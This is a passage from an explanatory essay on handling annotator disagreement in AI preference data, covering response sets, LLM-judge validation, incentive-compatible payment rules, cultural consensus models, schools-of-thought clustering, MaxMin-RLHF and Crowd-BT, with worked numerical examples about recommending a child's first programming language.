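Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of their paper on response sets, express the loss of information as an equation. Let $\theta$ list the share of annotators who hold each possible response set, and let $O$ list the share who pick each option in a forced choice. Then

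$$O = F\theta$$

Each column of the matrix $F$ belongs to one response set and gives the probabilities with which people who hold it pick each option. With two languages, the possible response sets are Scratch alone, Python alone, and both. People who accept only one language pick it. If people who accept both pick Scratch 60% of the time, the equation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} O_{\text{Scratch}} \\ O_{\text{Python}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{\text{Scratch only}} \\ \theta_{\text{Python only}} \\ \theta_{\text{both}} \end{pmatrix}$$

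Three quite different populations produce the same votes:

| Accept only Scratch | Accept only Python | Accept both | Vote (Scratch–Python) | Accept Scratch in total | Accept Python in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 60–40 | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60–40 | 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 60–40 | 80% | 70% |

The last population is an equal mix of the other two, and any other mix of them would also vote 60–40, so infinitely many values of $\theta$ fit. The three shares in $\theta$ must add up to 1, which leaves two unknowns, but the vote supplies only one number. The gap grows with more options. With four languages, there are 15 nonempty response sets and therefore 14 unknowns, but the vote supplies only three numbers.

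So far we have also assumed that we know $F$, which we normally don't. Suppose people who accept both languages pick Scratch 80% of the time, perhaps because it comes first in the list. If 75% of annotators accept both and 25% accept only Python, Scratch gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the votes, although everyone accepts Python and only 75% accept Scratch. Ranking the answers by votes can therefore put even these two in the wrong order.

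Mistakes add another matrix. Let $\theta^*$ list the response sets that annotators would hold on careful reflection, and let $E$ give the probability that someone with one response set reports another. Then

$$\theta = E\theta^*, \qquad O = FE\theta^*$$

If only Scratch is acceptable and 40% of annotators mistakenly tick only Python, $\theta^*$ is entirely on "Scratch only". $E$ then turns it into 60% "Scratch only" and 40% "Python only". If annotators make no mistakes but hold different standards, $\theta^*$ already has that 60–40 split, so the reported response sets are identical. Collecting response sets removes the ambiguity that $F$ creates but not the ambiguity from $E$, which is why error and different standards have the same entry in the first row of the earlier table. Guerdan and colleagues set annotator error aside in their main analysis, so their results apply most directly to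 careful annotators.

### Choosing the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues study how this affects LLM judges, large language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems in place of people. Before relying on a judge, developers check how well its ratings agree with human ones, usually on forced choices.

This check can rank the worse judge higher. Suppose that all annotators accept both Scratch and Python, but 60% vote for Scratch and 40% for Python when they must choose one. Judge A also accepts both, but picks Scratch in only 40% of its forced choices. Judge B accepts only Scratch in 60% of its runs and only Python in the other 40%. On forced choices, judge B matches the annotators exactly and judge A is off by 20 percentage points. On response sets, judge A matches exactly, while judge B's acceptance rate is 40 points too low for Scratch and 60 points too low for Python. Guerdan and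 colleagues recommend measuring the squared distance between the acceptance rates, which is 0 for judge A and 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 for judge B.

To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 tasks that involved rating properties such as the fluency or factual consistency of a text. The models answered each item repeatedly, both as a forced choice and as a response set. But the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to make an assumption about the human response sets.

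They described it with a single number, $\beta$, which is the probability that someone who picked the negative option would also have ticked the positive one. Suppose that 20% of annotators call a comment toxic and the rest call it not toxic. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the share who would tick "toxic" as a reasonable answer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. A filter that removes comments with a share of at least 0.4 would remove this one, but would keep it if it used the forced choices, where the share is only 0.2.

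The models varied widely in how they resolved such cases, with estimated $\beta$ ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. Guerdan and colleagues gave the simulated human response sets $\beta$ values from the range they had found in the models. They then selected a judge by each measure of agreement and tested how well it decided which outputs to filter and estimated how common a property is. Judges selected on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected on response sets.

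In one fluency comparison, a forced-choice measure favored GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the bias. But on one of the inference tasks, a forced-choice measure and the practical test favored the same model. One measure that compares the full distribution of votes, not just the majority labels, was also nearly as good as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Developers who have only forced choices should therefore at least keep the full distribution.

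These results show how much damage forced choices could do. How much they usually do depends on the true human $\beta$ for each task, which nobody had measured. The models are also old, and newer ones may resolve such cases more like people do, but forced choices alone could not show whether that is true.

The experiments suggest that developers can measure $\beta$ by asking both questions for a small part of the data and counting how many of the people who picked the negative option also ticked the positive one. Estimates from only 100 such paired ratings worked almost as well for selecting judges as full knowledge of how people turn response sets into choices. The calculation assumes that $\beta$ is the same for every item in a task. That may be tolerable if raters are always judging whether a comment is toxic. It is much less plausible for open-ended prompts, because the share of Python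 voters who would also accept Scratch is of little use for predicting the answers to a question on wedding speeches.

### Paying people to tick honestly

*Approval voting* lets each voter select every option they approve of. Paid annotators might tick every answer to save effort, and *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) looks for a payment rule that prevents this. The paper uses approval voting for questions with exactly one correct answer, so a tick means "this could be the right answer", not "this is one of the acceptable answers".

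Even in that setting, letting annotators tick several options keeps information that a single choice loses. In their example, one annotator thinks an animal in a photo is a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each must choose one, they might say "leopard" and "jaguar", which is a tie. If both can tick two options, "cheetah" gets two votes and the others get one each.

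The payment depends on a few test questions with known answers, which developers mix in at random. An annotator gets a guaranteed amount $m$, plus a bonus if their ticks include the right answer on every test question. If the right answer is missing even once, the bonus is zero. Otherwise, the total payment is

$$m + b\,(1-\rho)^{\sum_g (n_g - 1)}$$

where $b$ is the largest possible bonus and $n_g$ is the number of options the annotator ticked on test question $g$. Each tick beyond the first on a question cuts the bonus by the fraction $\rho$.

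Suppose there is one test question, a bonus of $1 and a $\rho$ of 0.1. An annotator gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.70, "leopard" 0.25, "jaguar" 0.05 and "tiger" 0.

| Options ticked | Chance that they include the right one | Bonus if they do | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.70 | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| Cheetah, leopard | 0.95 | $0.90 | $0.855 |
| Cheetah, leopard, jaguar | 1.00 | $0.81 | $0.81 |
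| All four | 1.00 | $0.729 | $0.729 |

The annotator does best by ticking two options. In general, let $S$ be the total probability of the ticked options, including a new one with probability $p$. The extra tick is worthwhile if $S(1-\rho) > S - p$, which simplifies to $p/S > \rho$. An annotator should therefore keep adding options, starting with the most likely, as long as each makes up more than a fraction $\rho$ of the total. Here "leopard" makes up 0.25/0.95 = 26% and "jaguar" only 5%.

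Shah and colleagues originally wanted annotators to tick every option that they thought had any chance of being right, which would include the jaguar. They prove that no payment rule can guarantee this. An extra tick has to lower the payment, or people would lose nothing by ticking everything, but however small the reduction, some option will be too unlikely to be worth ticking. They therefore assume that people don't hold such fine-grained beliefs, and that each option has a probability of either zero or more than $\rho$. With that assumption, the rule rewards honest ticking. They also prove that it pays less to someone who ticks everything than any other rule that rewards honest ticking and has the same maximum payment. With five test questions, four options each and a $\rho$ of 0.1, that person keeps 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of the bonus. With a $\rho$ of 0.2, it is 3.5%.

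Shah and colleagues tried the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in three experiments with over 200 workers each. The workers identified languages, animals or textures under one of four combinations of question format and payment. More than 40% of the responses to the approval-voting questions contained two or three ticks. In all three experiments, the number and accuracy of the ticks differed significantly between this payment rule and a fixed bonus. Nobody complained about the rule or the format. Shah and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and they did not test whether combining several people's ticks gives more accurate answers.

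The rule would reward annotators for leaving out good answers when a question has several acceptable ones. Suppose the test question is the programming prompt and an annotator is certain that both Scratch and Python are acceptable. If one acceptable tick is enough to earn the bonus, ticking Scratch alone pays $1.00 and ticking both pays $0.90.

Shah and colleagues propose an alternative, for a slightly different goal, that adapts better. In effect, it charges a small amount $\sigma$ for every tick and pays 1 for the correct option. Ticking an option with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected value of $p - \sigma$, so annotators gain on average by ticking any option whose probability is above $\sigma$. This still holds if several options are correct and each correct tick earns 1, because the value of one tick doesn't depend on the others. With a $\sigma$ of 0.4, an annotator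 who is sure about both languages would gain 0.6 from each. But developers would need test questions with complete lists of acceptable answers, which are hard to draw up for open-ended prompts.

### Asking people to defend their labels

An annotator who honestly misreads an item will make the same mistake under any payment rule, and the votes alone won't reveal it. To find such mistakes, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators in VariErr NLI write a reason for each label and judge the reasons at least a month later. As the opening section reported, their rule classed about 15% of the distinct labels as errors.

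An annotator might have answered the programming prompt with "Python, because it is useful at work." When they see this reason next to the prompt a month later, they would probably reject it if they had overlooked the child's age. The rule would count Python as an error if everyone who proposed it rejected their own reason. Otherwise, Python would remain a valid label.

This rule separates errors from everything else, but it doesn't distinguish between several acceptable answers and different standards. To tell those apart, we have to look at how annotators judge one another's reasons, which VariErr NLI also recorded. If people who proposed Scratch accept the reasons for Python and vice versa, both groups find both answers acceptable. If each group stands by its own reasons and rejects the other's, they have different standards.

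The rule can also err in two ways. It accepts a misreading that an annotator still holds after the month, or a bad answer that one annotator stubbornly supports. It also drops a good label if its only author changes their mind, and with only four annotators, many labels are likely to have a single author.

The procedure takes a lot of work. Besides writing the reasons, the four annotators each judged every reason, for a total of 7,732 judgments on 500 items, or about 15 per item. This was manageable because the items were short sentence pairs. With pairs of long chatbot responses, developers could probably do it only for a sample, or for items on which the response sets conflict.

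### Ratings without a settled view behind them

In all three situations, annotators have a view to report. But suppose that nobody has an opinion about programming languages for children and that 60% of annotators click the first option. If Scratch is listed first, the vote is again 60–40. We could detect this by reversing the order for half of the annotators, since Python would then get 60% in that half.

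Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings used to train chatbots have this problem to some degree. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no stable opinion and answered anyway. Later researchers found that answers change a lot when a survey includes an "I don't know" option. Other experiments showed that people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever stands out at that moment. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate.

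On this basis, Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view. They recommend excluding it or giving it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is a view that the annotator forms on the spot and that changes with the context. It contains some information, but calls for better questions and cautious interpretation.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a confusing task or a careless reading. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
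- A *genuine preference* is a real attitude, and developers can use it for training.

To tell these apart, they propose four consistency checks, each of which repeats a question while changing something that should not matter.

| Check | What changes | What an inconsistent annotator may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the date | Any view at all |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A view formed before the question |
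| Order | The order of the options | The effort to weigh both options |
| Cross-item | The item, but not the value at stake | A coherent position on that value |

Ghafouri and colleagues ran the temporal check on PRISM, the dataset in which one annotator gave the same greeting three very different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent cases, 44 involved identical prompts and responses, with scores differing by an average of 35 points out of 100. The researchers classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another.

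The classification partly follows from the definitions. They classify an inconsistency as a non-attitude if the content offers nothing to have a view about, and as a constructed preference if it does. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but a greeting could hardly have been classified any other way. The size of the inconsistencies is firmer evidence than the split between the categories.

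For the framing check, they used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same annotators had rated, and judged three of them equivalent in meaning. On those three, annotators gave scores within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. With only three pairs, the percentages might be quite different for another set.

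The inconsistency also affected the merged ratings. Annotators who were less consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency doesn't just average out.

Part of the link may simply reflect how people use the scale, though. Someone who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely produce a difference of 15 points, even if they rate carelessly, so they would appear both consistent and strict. Filtering by consistency could then favor people who use only the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models trained on the data.

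They also consider whether inattention could explain their results. They reply that the inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. The inconsistencies also vary with wording and content, which careless clicking alone would not explain. The annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits did not predict who would be inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen for inconsistency in advance.

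Consistency checks can mislead when items have several acceptable answers. An annotator who likes Scratch and Python equally might pick one today and the other next month. Their view that both are good hasn't changed, but a check that compares their forced choices over time would count them as inconsistent. A developer who filtered out such annotators would lose the people with the widest response sets and keep those who accept only one answer. Scores are less prone to this problem because the annotator can give both languages a 90 every time. Response sets also avoid it if developers repeat the question about which answers are acceptable instead of the forced choice.

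Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when someone's choices vary with context, the variation may express a real preference. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time, for example, may weakly prefer A, and training on that variation can make sense. They are concerned about variation that reflects no preference or that follows irrelevant features such as wording. Asking for reasons can help here too, since someone who clicked at random will struggle to explain the choice.

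### Cost and leniency

Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting response sets, which requires annotators to tick every reasonable option, may tire them and raise the price of each rating. Developers could buy more forced choices for the same money, but the binomial calculation shows that these would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely, without helping to determine whether Python is acceptable.

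The amount of extra work also depends on the item. A careful annotator has to read two long chatbot responses before choosing between them, so saying whether each one is acceptable adds little work. Checking every option in a list of 28 emotions takes much longer than picking the first that fits. In that case, developers can collect response sets for a sample of items and use them to interpret the rest.

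Sometimes asking a better question takes almost no extra work. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that developers first try to remove ambiguity from the task, for example by adding a clearly defined "tie" option to comparisons. Two buttons, "both acceptable" and "neither acceptable", would be more informative than a single "tie".

The other objection is that lenient annotators will tick everything. If two people out of ten do so, COBOL will have 20% approval as a child's first programming language, enough to pass a low threshold, even if the other eight find the idea absurd. A model that estimates each annotator's sensitivity and specificity separately can correct for this. Someone who ticks every option has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so their tick multiplies the odds that an answer is acceptable by 1/(1 − 0) = 1, leaving them unchanged.

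An annotator who ticks almost everything can still be useful. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.30, a tick multiplies the odds that an option is acceptable by only 1.4, but a missing tick divides them by 6. If this person leaves out COBOL, that is useful evidence against it. The model has to learn that the annotator is lenient, which a strong prior towards high specificity would hinder. Developers can help by adding a few options that nobody could reasonably accept and counting how often each annotator ticks them.

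Annotators can also tick too few options, and a missing tick may only mean that they stopped reading. Requiring a yes or no on every option takes more clicks, but it prevents this problem because annotators must explicitly reject an option instead of leaving it blank.

Neither precaution helps with someone who reads every option carefully and sincerely thinks JavaScript is fine for a ten-year-old. That person may select the same answers as a lenient annotator who leaves out only the absurd ones. If the other annotators all reject JavaScript, an aggregation model will treat the two alike.

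## Annotators who hold different standards

If twenty of a hundred annotators accept JavaScript for the ten-year-old, and the same twenty also agree with each other on other prompts about what children should learn, they probably share a standard. This differs from one person accepting several answers, because an answer that suits one group may be unacceptable to another, and the same people may be outvoted on prompt after prompt.

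One forced choice per person can't reveal such groups, so the methods in this section look at who agrees with whom over many items.

### One answer key, inferred from agreement

Anthropologists face this problem when they ask villagers which diseases are contagious, because they don't know the locally accepted answers or which villagers know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced *cultural consensus theory*, which estimates both from the villagers' answers. A "correct" answer here is the one that the group's shared beliefs support, even if it is medically wrong. The full list of correct answers is the *answer key*.

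In the model, annotator $i$ knows the answer to a fraction $D_i$ of the questions, called their *competence*, and otherwise guesses evenly among $L$ options. If two annotators both know an answer, they always match. If at least one of them is guessing, they match with probability $1/L$. The probability of a match is therefore

$$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_i D_j = \frac{L M_{ij} - 1}{L - 1}$$

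The second formula corrects the observed matches for guessing. It doesn't use the correct answers, so we can estimate competence before we know them. Each pair of annotators gives one equation, so three annotators give three equations, which is enough to solve for their three competences.

Romney and colleagues give data for students who answered 40 true/false questions. Student A matched B on 27 questions and C on 25, while B and C matched on 34. Corrected for guessing, these agreements are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives $D_A^2 = 0.35 \times 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.125$, so A's competence is 0.35. B's is 0.99 and C's is 0.71. The students' real scores, also corrected for guessing, were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. With more annotators, the equations no longer fit exactly, so the method estimates competences by minimizing the squared errors. Adding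 a fourth, weak student changed the three estimates to 0.36, 0.90 and 0.76.

Once we have the competences, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer, much as in Dawid and Skene's E-step. Using the four students' answers, this got 37 of the 40 questions right. Using the answers of all 41 students in the study, it got 39 right, and the competences estimated from agreement had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' real scores. The one question it got wrong was a false statement that most students believed, that Burton is the last name of the star of *Spartacus*.

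### How many answer keys?

The model assumes that all annotators share one answer key, and Romney and colleagues provide a way to check this. If there is one key, the corrected agreement between any two annotators is the product of their competences, so a single factor explains the whole table of agreements and no annotator has a negative score on it. Factor analysis tests this by splitting the table into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement it explains.

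Romney and colleagues applied the check to answers from two dozen people in Guatemala about 27 diseases. For the question of whether each disease was contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, which is consistent with a single answer key. For the question of whether each disease needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people who answered had negative scores on the first. They concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

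Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. Their method assigns people to groups at random, works out each group's most likely answers, moves each person to the group that best explains their answers, and repeats. They run it with different numbers of groups and compare the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

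For the hot–cold question, two groups fitted best. They largely agreed on 13 of the diseases. On the other 14, one group tended to recommend hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, while the other did the opposite. The correlation between contagion and hot remedies was 0.79 in the first group and −0.85 in the second. The apparent confusion may therefore have been two opposite rules. However, the sample was small, and Mueller and Veinott found the rules only after forming the groups. Romney and colleagues had also tested the 12 people with positive scores separately and found no single key even among them.

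A second example shows why counting large factors isn't enough. Mueller and Veinott analysed 19 US Senate votes that a union federation had picked as important to its members. More than half of the senators had negative scores on the first factor, which is evidence against a consensus, even though that factor explained 92% of the variance, 25 times as much as the next. The mixture method found four groups without using party membership. Three contained members of only one party, and the fourth had 14 Democrats, an independent and one Republican.

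This happens, for example, when ten annotators never make mistakes but six follow one standard and four follow another. The table shows the eigenvalues for yes/no questions.

| Questions on which the two standards agree | Corrected agreement between the groups | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

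In the first row, the standards are exact opposites, so one factor explains everything and the split shows only in the signs. In the second, each group has its own factor. In the last, the standards are so similar that the second factor almost disappears. In real data, random errors could easily hide it.

Anders and Batchelder extended the theory itself to several answer keys in 2012, for yes/no questions. Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, cover ordered ratings, and Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, cover answers on a continuous scale. In these models, each annotator follows one of $V$ keys. The correlation between two annotators' answers is then

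$$\rho(X_i, X_j) = \rho(X_i, T_i)\,\rho(X_j, T_j)\,\rho(T_i, T_j)$$

where $T_i$ is the key that annotator $i$ follows. The first two terms measure how well each annotator knows their own key, and the third how similar the keys are. If both follow the same key, the third term is 1.

To choose $V$, Anders and colleagues fit the model with one key, then two, and so on. After each fit, they generate 500 artificial datasets from the model and compare the eigenvalues with those of the real data. They keep the smallest number of keys that reproduces the real data's eigenvalue pattern. In a test with three simulated groups of 20 people each and 30 questions, one key reproduced only the first large eigenvalue and two keys only the first two. Three keys reproduced the full pattern, and the model put all 60 people in the right group. When they allowed a fourth key, the model assigned nobody to it.

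This is a sensible check, but a researcher has to judge by eye whether the patterns match, and the simulated data came from the same model that was being fitted. It also needs people to have answered the same questions. Anders and colleagues could recover groups with as few as six members using 30 questions, or with 25 members using nine questions. Annotators of chatbot responses often have far less overlap. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, criticize the theory as ineffective with sparse data and propose an extension to handle it.

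### Schools of thought

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, cluster the annotators' answers to each item separately, rather than looking for groups that stay the same across all items. They call these clusters *schools of thought*. They treat an annotator whose answers usually fall in large clusters as reliable, and one whose answers rarely resemble anyone else's as unreliable.

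Their method never has to decide exactly who belongs to which cluster. It calculates the probability that annotators $i$ and $j$ are in the same cluster on item $k$ from the squared distance $D^k_{ij}$ between their answers:

$$P(\text{same cluster}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta_k D^k_{ij} + \beta_{k0})}$$

Here $\beta_k$ and $\beta_{k0}$ depend on how widely the answers to that item spread. Adding up these probabilities over all annotators gives the expected size of $i$'s cluster, $z_{ik}$. The method then looks for the two sets of numbers that best satisfy

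$$z_{ik} \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_k$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the annotator's reliability and $\mu_k$ is the item's clarity. An annotator with one unusual answer keeps a high $\lambda_i$, but one who is isolated on nearly every item doesn't. The items themselves get only a clarity score. Tian and Zhu, in *Uncovering the Latent Structures of Crowd Labeling*, a later paper by a different Tian, sort items into classes as well.

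In the 2012 experiment, 402 paid online workers did nine tasks. They picked out images that contained a certain kind of object in three tasks, chose the most beautiful images in two, and counted objects in a picture in four. Tian and Zhu estimated each worker's reliability from the five image-selection tasks and checked it on the counting tasks. In most comparisons, the workers with the highest reliability scores gave much more consistent counts than those with the lowest, so reliability can carry over from one kind of task to another.

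They also used the scores to estimate the counts. The correct answers, by their own count, were 65, 5, 8 and 27. The five most reliable workers gave 65, 5, 8 and 26, whereas the averages over all 402 workers were 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

The method has a weakness, however, which shows in the results for the picture with 65 objects. The picture contained drawings of human figures, and workers were asked how many humans it showed. Most counted the figures, but a smaller group answered zero, presumably because a drawing isn't a human. That standard is defensible, but the method always ranks these workers below those who answered 65, because they form a smaller cluster. Tian and Zhu present this as an advantage, since a rival method sometimes trusted the zero group and gave what they considered the wrong count.

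The same thing would happen with the programming prompt. Suppose 60 annotators always follow one standard, 30 always follow another, and 10 give answers that nobody else gives. The clusters have sizes of 60, 30 and 1 on every item, so the reliability scores are in the same proportions. The method correctly identifies the ten isolated annotators, but it also rates careful annotators who follow the less common standard half as reliable as those who follow the more common one. A developer could avoid this by using cluster size only to screen out isolated annotators, then comparing the rest with others who follow the same standard.

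The clarity score doesn't separate matters of taste from difficult questions either. The two beauty tasks scored about 12 and counting five humans scored 69, but counting partly hidden apples, which has a correct answer, scored only 10. On the beauty tasks, almost everyone chose a different set of images, so there were hardly any schools of thought to find. An annotator with refined taste and one who clicked at random could each choose a set that no one else chose.

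### Small groups and shared mistakes

Suppose six of 100 annotators give the same unusual answers to six of 30 yes/no questions. They may share a real standard, or they may all have misread the instructions in the same way. A mixture model would give them their own answer key in either case, because it uses only the pattern of agreement.

The *Spartacus* question shows that even a majority can share a mistake. To tell a mistake from a different standard, developers can give people the information they lacked. Someone who confused two actors would change their answer after seeing the cast list, but someone who thinks a drawing isn't a human already knows that it is a drawing. In subtler cases, developers can ask the group for reasons and check whether its members apply them to new items. If six people reject Scratch because they want a language that the child can still use at eighteen, they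 should also reject other tools that a child will outgrow. People who consistently misread the instructions can pass this test too, so developers should also restate the instructions and see whether the answers change.

A real group can also be too small to detect. For firmly held views, Mueller and Veinott use a model in which a person departs from their group's key on about 5% of questions. Each question on which someone departs from the majority key but follows a minority key then makes the minority key 0.95/0.05 = 19 times more likely. But a separate key for 30 questions adds 30 parameters, and with 100 annotators the BIC penalty for these is 30 × ln 100 = 138 points. If the minority standard differs on six questions, the group needs six members to outweigh that penalty, even if they follow it perfectly. If it differs on only three, the group needs about a dozen.

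Below that size, the model would treat the group as careless members of the majority. Anders and colleagues likewise warn that their eigenvalue check can miss groups that are small compared with the largest one. Lowering the penalty would reveal smaller groups, but the model would also count more coincidences and shared mistakes as separate standards. If developers already know of a small group whose views matter, such as blind users rating image descriptions, they should recruit more of its members or analyse their ratings separately rather than rely on an algorithm to discover a group of three.

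### Several reward models

Chatbot developers can apply the same idea to pairwise comparisons by fitting a separate reward model for each group. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues do this with EM. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best explains all of that annotator's choices. It then refits each model to its annotators' choices and repeats.

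Suppose the first reward model scores Scratch two points above Python and the second does the reverse. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator picks Scratch with a probability of 0.88 under the first model and 0.12 under the second. If the groups are equally common, one vote for Scratch gives odds of about 7 to 1 that the annotator belongs to the first group. Three such votes on separate prompts give odds of about 400 to 1, but if one of the three goes to the second group's favorite, the odds are only about 7 to 1. The method therefore needs several comparisons per annotator, on prompts where the groups differ. It also needs a record of which votes came from the same person, which a dataset of merged labels lacks.

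The second stage trains one language model for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; E_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r_u(y)\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $y$ is a response it produces and $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model. The formula leaves out the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Training first raises the average score of the worst-off group. If another group then has the lowest average score, training raises that group's score instead.

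Chakraborty and colleagues report that, compared with standard RLHF, their method improved win rates by over 16% on average and by over 33% for minority groups, without making results worse for majority groups. But their experiments used small language models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, and groups whose contrasting preferences the researchers had specified. Finding groups that nobody has defined in advance, from a few comparisons per person, is harder.

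Made-up scores for the programming prompt show the method's appeal and its main risks. Group 1 has 78 annotators who want an easy start, and group 2 has 20 who want a language that lasts. Group 3 has two who overlooked the child's age and want a language for work.

| Response | Group 1 (78) | Group 2 (20) | Group 3 (2) | Average over annotators | Lowest score, groups 1 and 2 | Lowest score, all groups |
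|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Python | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Scratch now, Python later | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average favors Scratch, which gives group 2 nothing. If we count only the first two groups, the max–min rule chooses the combined answer, which both groups find reasonable. But if EM fits a separate reward model to the two mistaken annotators, the rule switches to Python, and the score for 78 people falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Because the rule protects the worst-off group however small it is, a shared mistake can affect the result as much as a real standard.

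The rule also needs scores that mean the same thing for every group, which comparisons alone don't provide. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. If we add 1 to all of group 2's scores, the model still predicts the same votes, but the lowest score across the first two groups becomes 1.0 for Scratch and 0.7 for the combined answer, so the max–min rule would choose Scratch. Developers have to set a common scale, for example by giving each group's worst response a score of 0 and its best a score of 1, but this scale would treat a mild preference in one group as equal to a strong one in another.

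### Whose standard should count?

Even if we knew every group's size and exact standard, we would still have to decide what the chatbot should say.

The best case for following the majority is that it disappoints the fewest people when only one answer is possible. The rule is also easy to explain, and two confused annotators can't change the result. But it counts annotators, who may be very different from the people who will use the chatbot. If 60% of the annotators want an easy start but 60% of the parents asking the question want a language that lasts, developers have no special reason to follow the annotators' majority. They would have to reweight the groups of annotators to match the users. Even then, a stable minority of 40% could lose on every prompt where the standards differ.

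Protecting the worst-off group makes most sense when the majority loses little by compromising or when a bad answer seriously harms the minority. In the table, the combined answer gives each member of group 1 0.3 points less and each member of group 2 0.6 points more. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to might well prefer that to a large chance of 1.0 and a smaller chance of zero. The case is weaker if the rule makes a large group much worse off to help a tiny one slightly. Developers should therefore check that a group's standard is real before protecting it this way, and might limit how much the other groups can lose.

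Keeping the answers separate avoids this trade-off. A chatbot could recommend Scratch for an easy start and Python for a language to grow into, or ask the parent which matters more. This works well for advice, because both groups get an answer they accept and the parent learns what the choice depends on. But a list of answers for eight different groups would be too long to be useful. The chatbot could also use a different reward model for each kind of user, but it would have to find out which standard a user holds. Some decisions can't be split. If two groups disagree on whether a comment is abusive, a forum's filter must still either show it or remove it.

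## Using reliability estimates in preference training

Fitting a separate reward model to each group takes many comparisons per annotator and leaves developers with several models to reconcile. A simpler approach keeps one set of scores for everyone and weights each annotator's votes by their track record.

### Adding annotator accuracy to Bradley–Terry

The plain Bradley–Terry model can explain a split vote in only one way, by giving the two responses similar scores. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, add a second explanation, which is that some annotators are unreliable. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives annotator $k$ an accuracy $\eta_k$, the probability that the annotator reports the true preference and not its opposite:

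$$P(A \succ_k B) = \eta_k \, \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} + (1 - \eta_k)\, \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two items. If A's score is two points higher, the plain model gives A a probability of 0.88. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 then picks A with probability 0.80, and one who clicks at random ($\eta = 0.5$) picks it with probability 0.50. Random votes are equally probable whatever the scores are, so they don't affect the scores. An annotator with an accuracy of 0 picks A with probability 0.12, and the model reverses their votes, which corrects the data of someone who misunderstood the task and always marked the worse item.

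If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 for every annotator, so picking either answer doesn't lower an annotator's estimated reliability. Dawid and Skene's model with two labels doesn't allow this, because it assumes that one of the labels is wrong.

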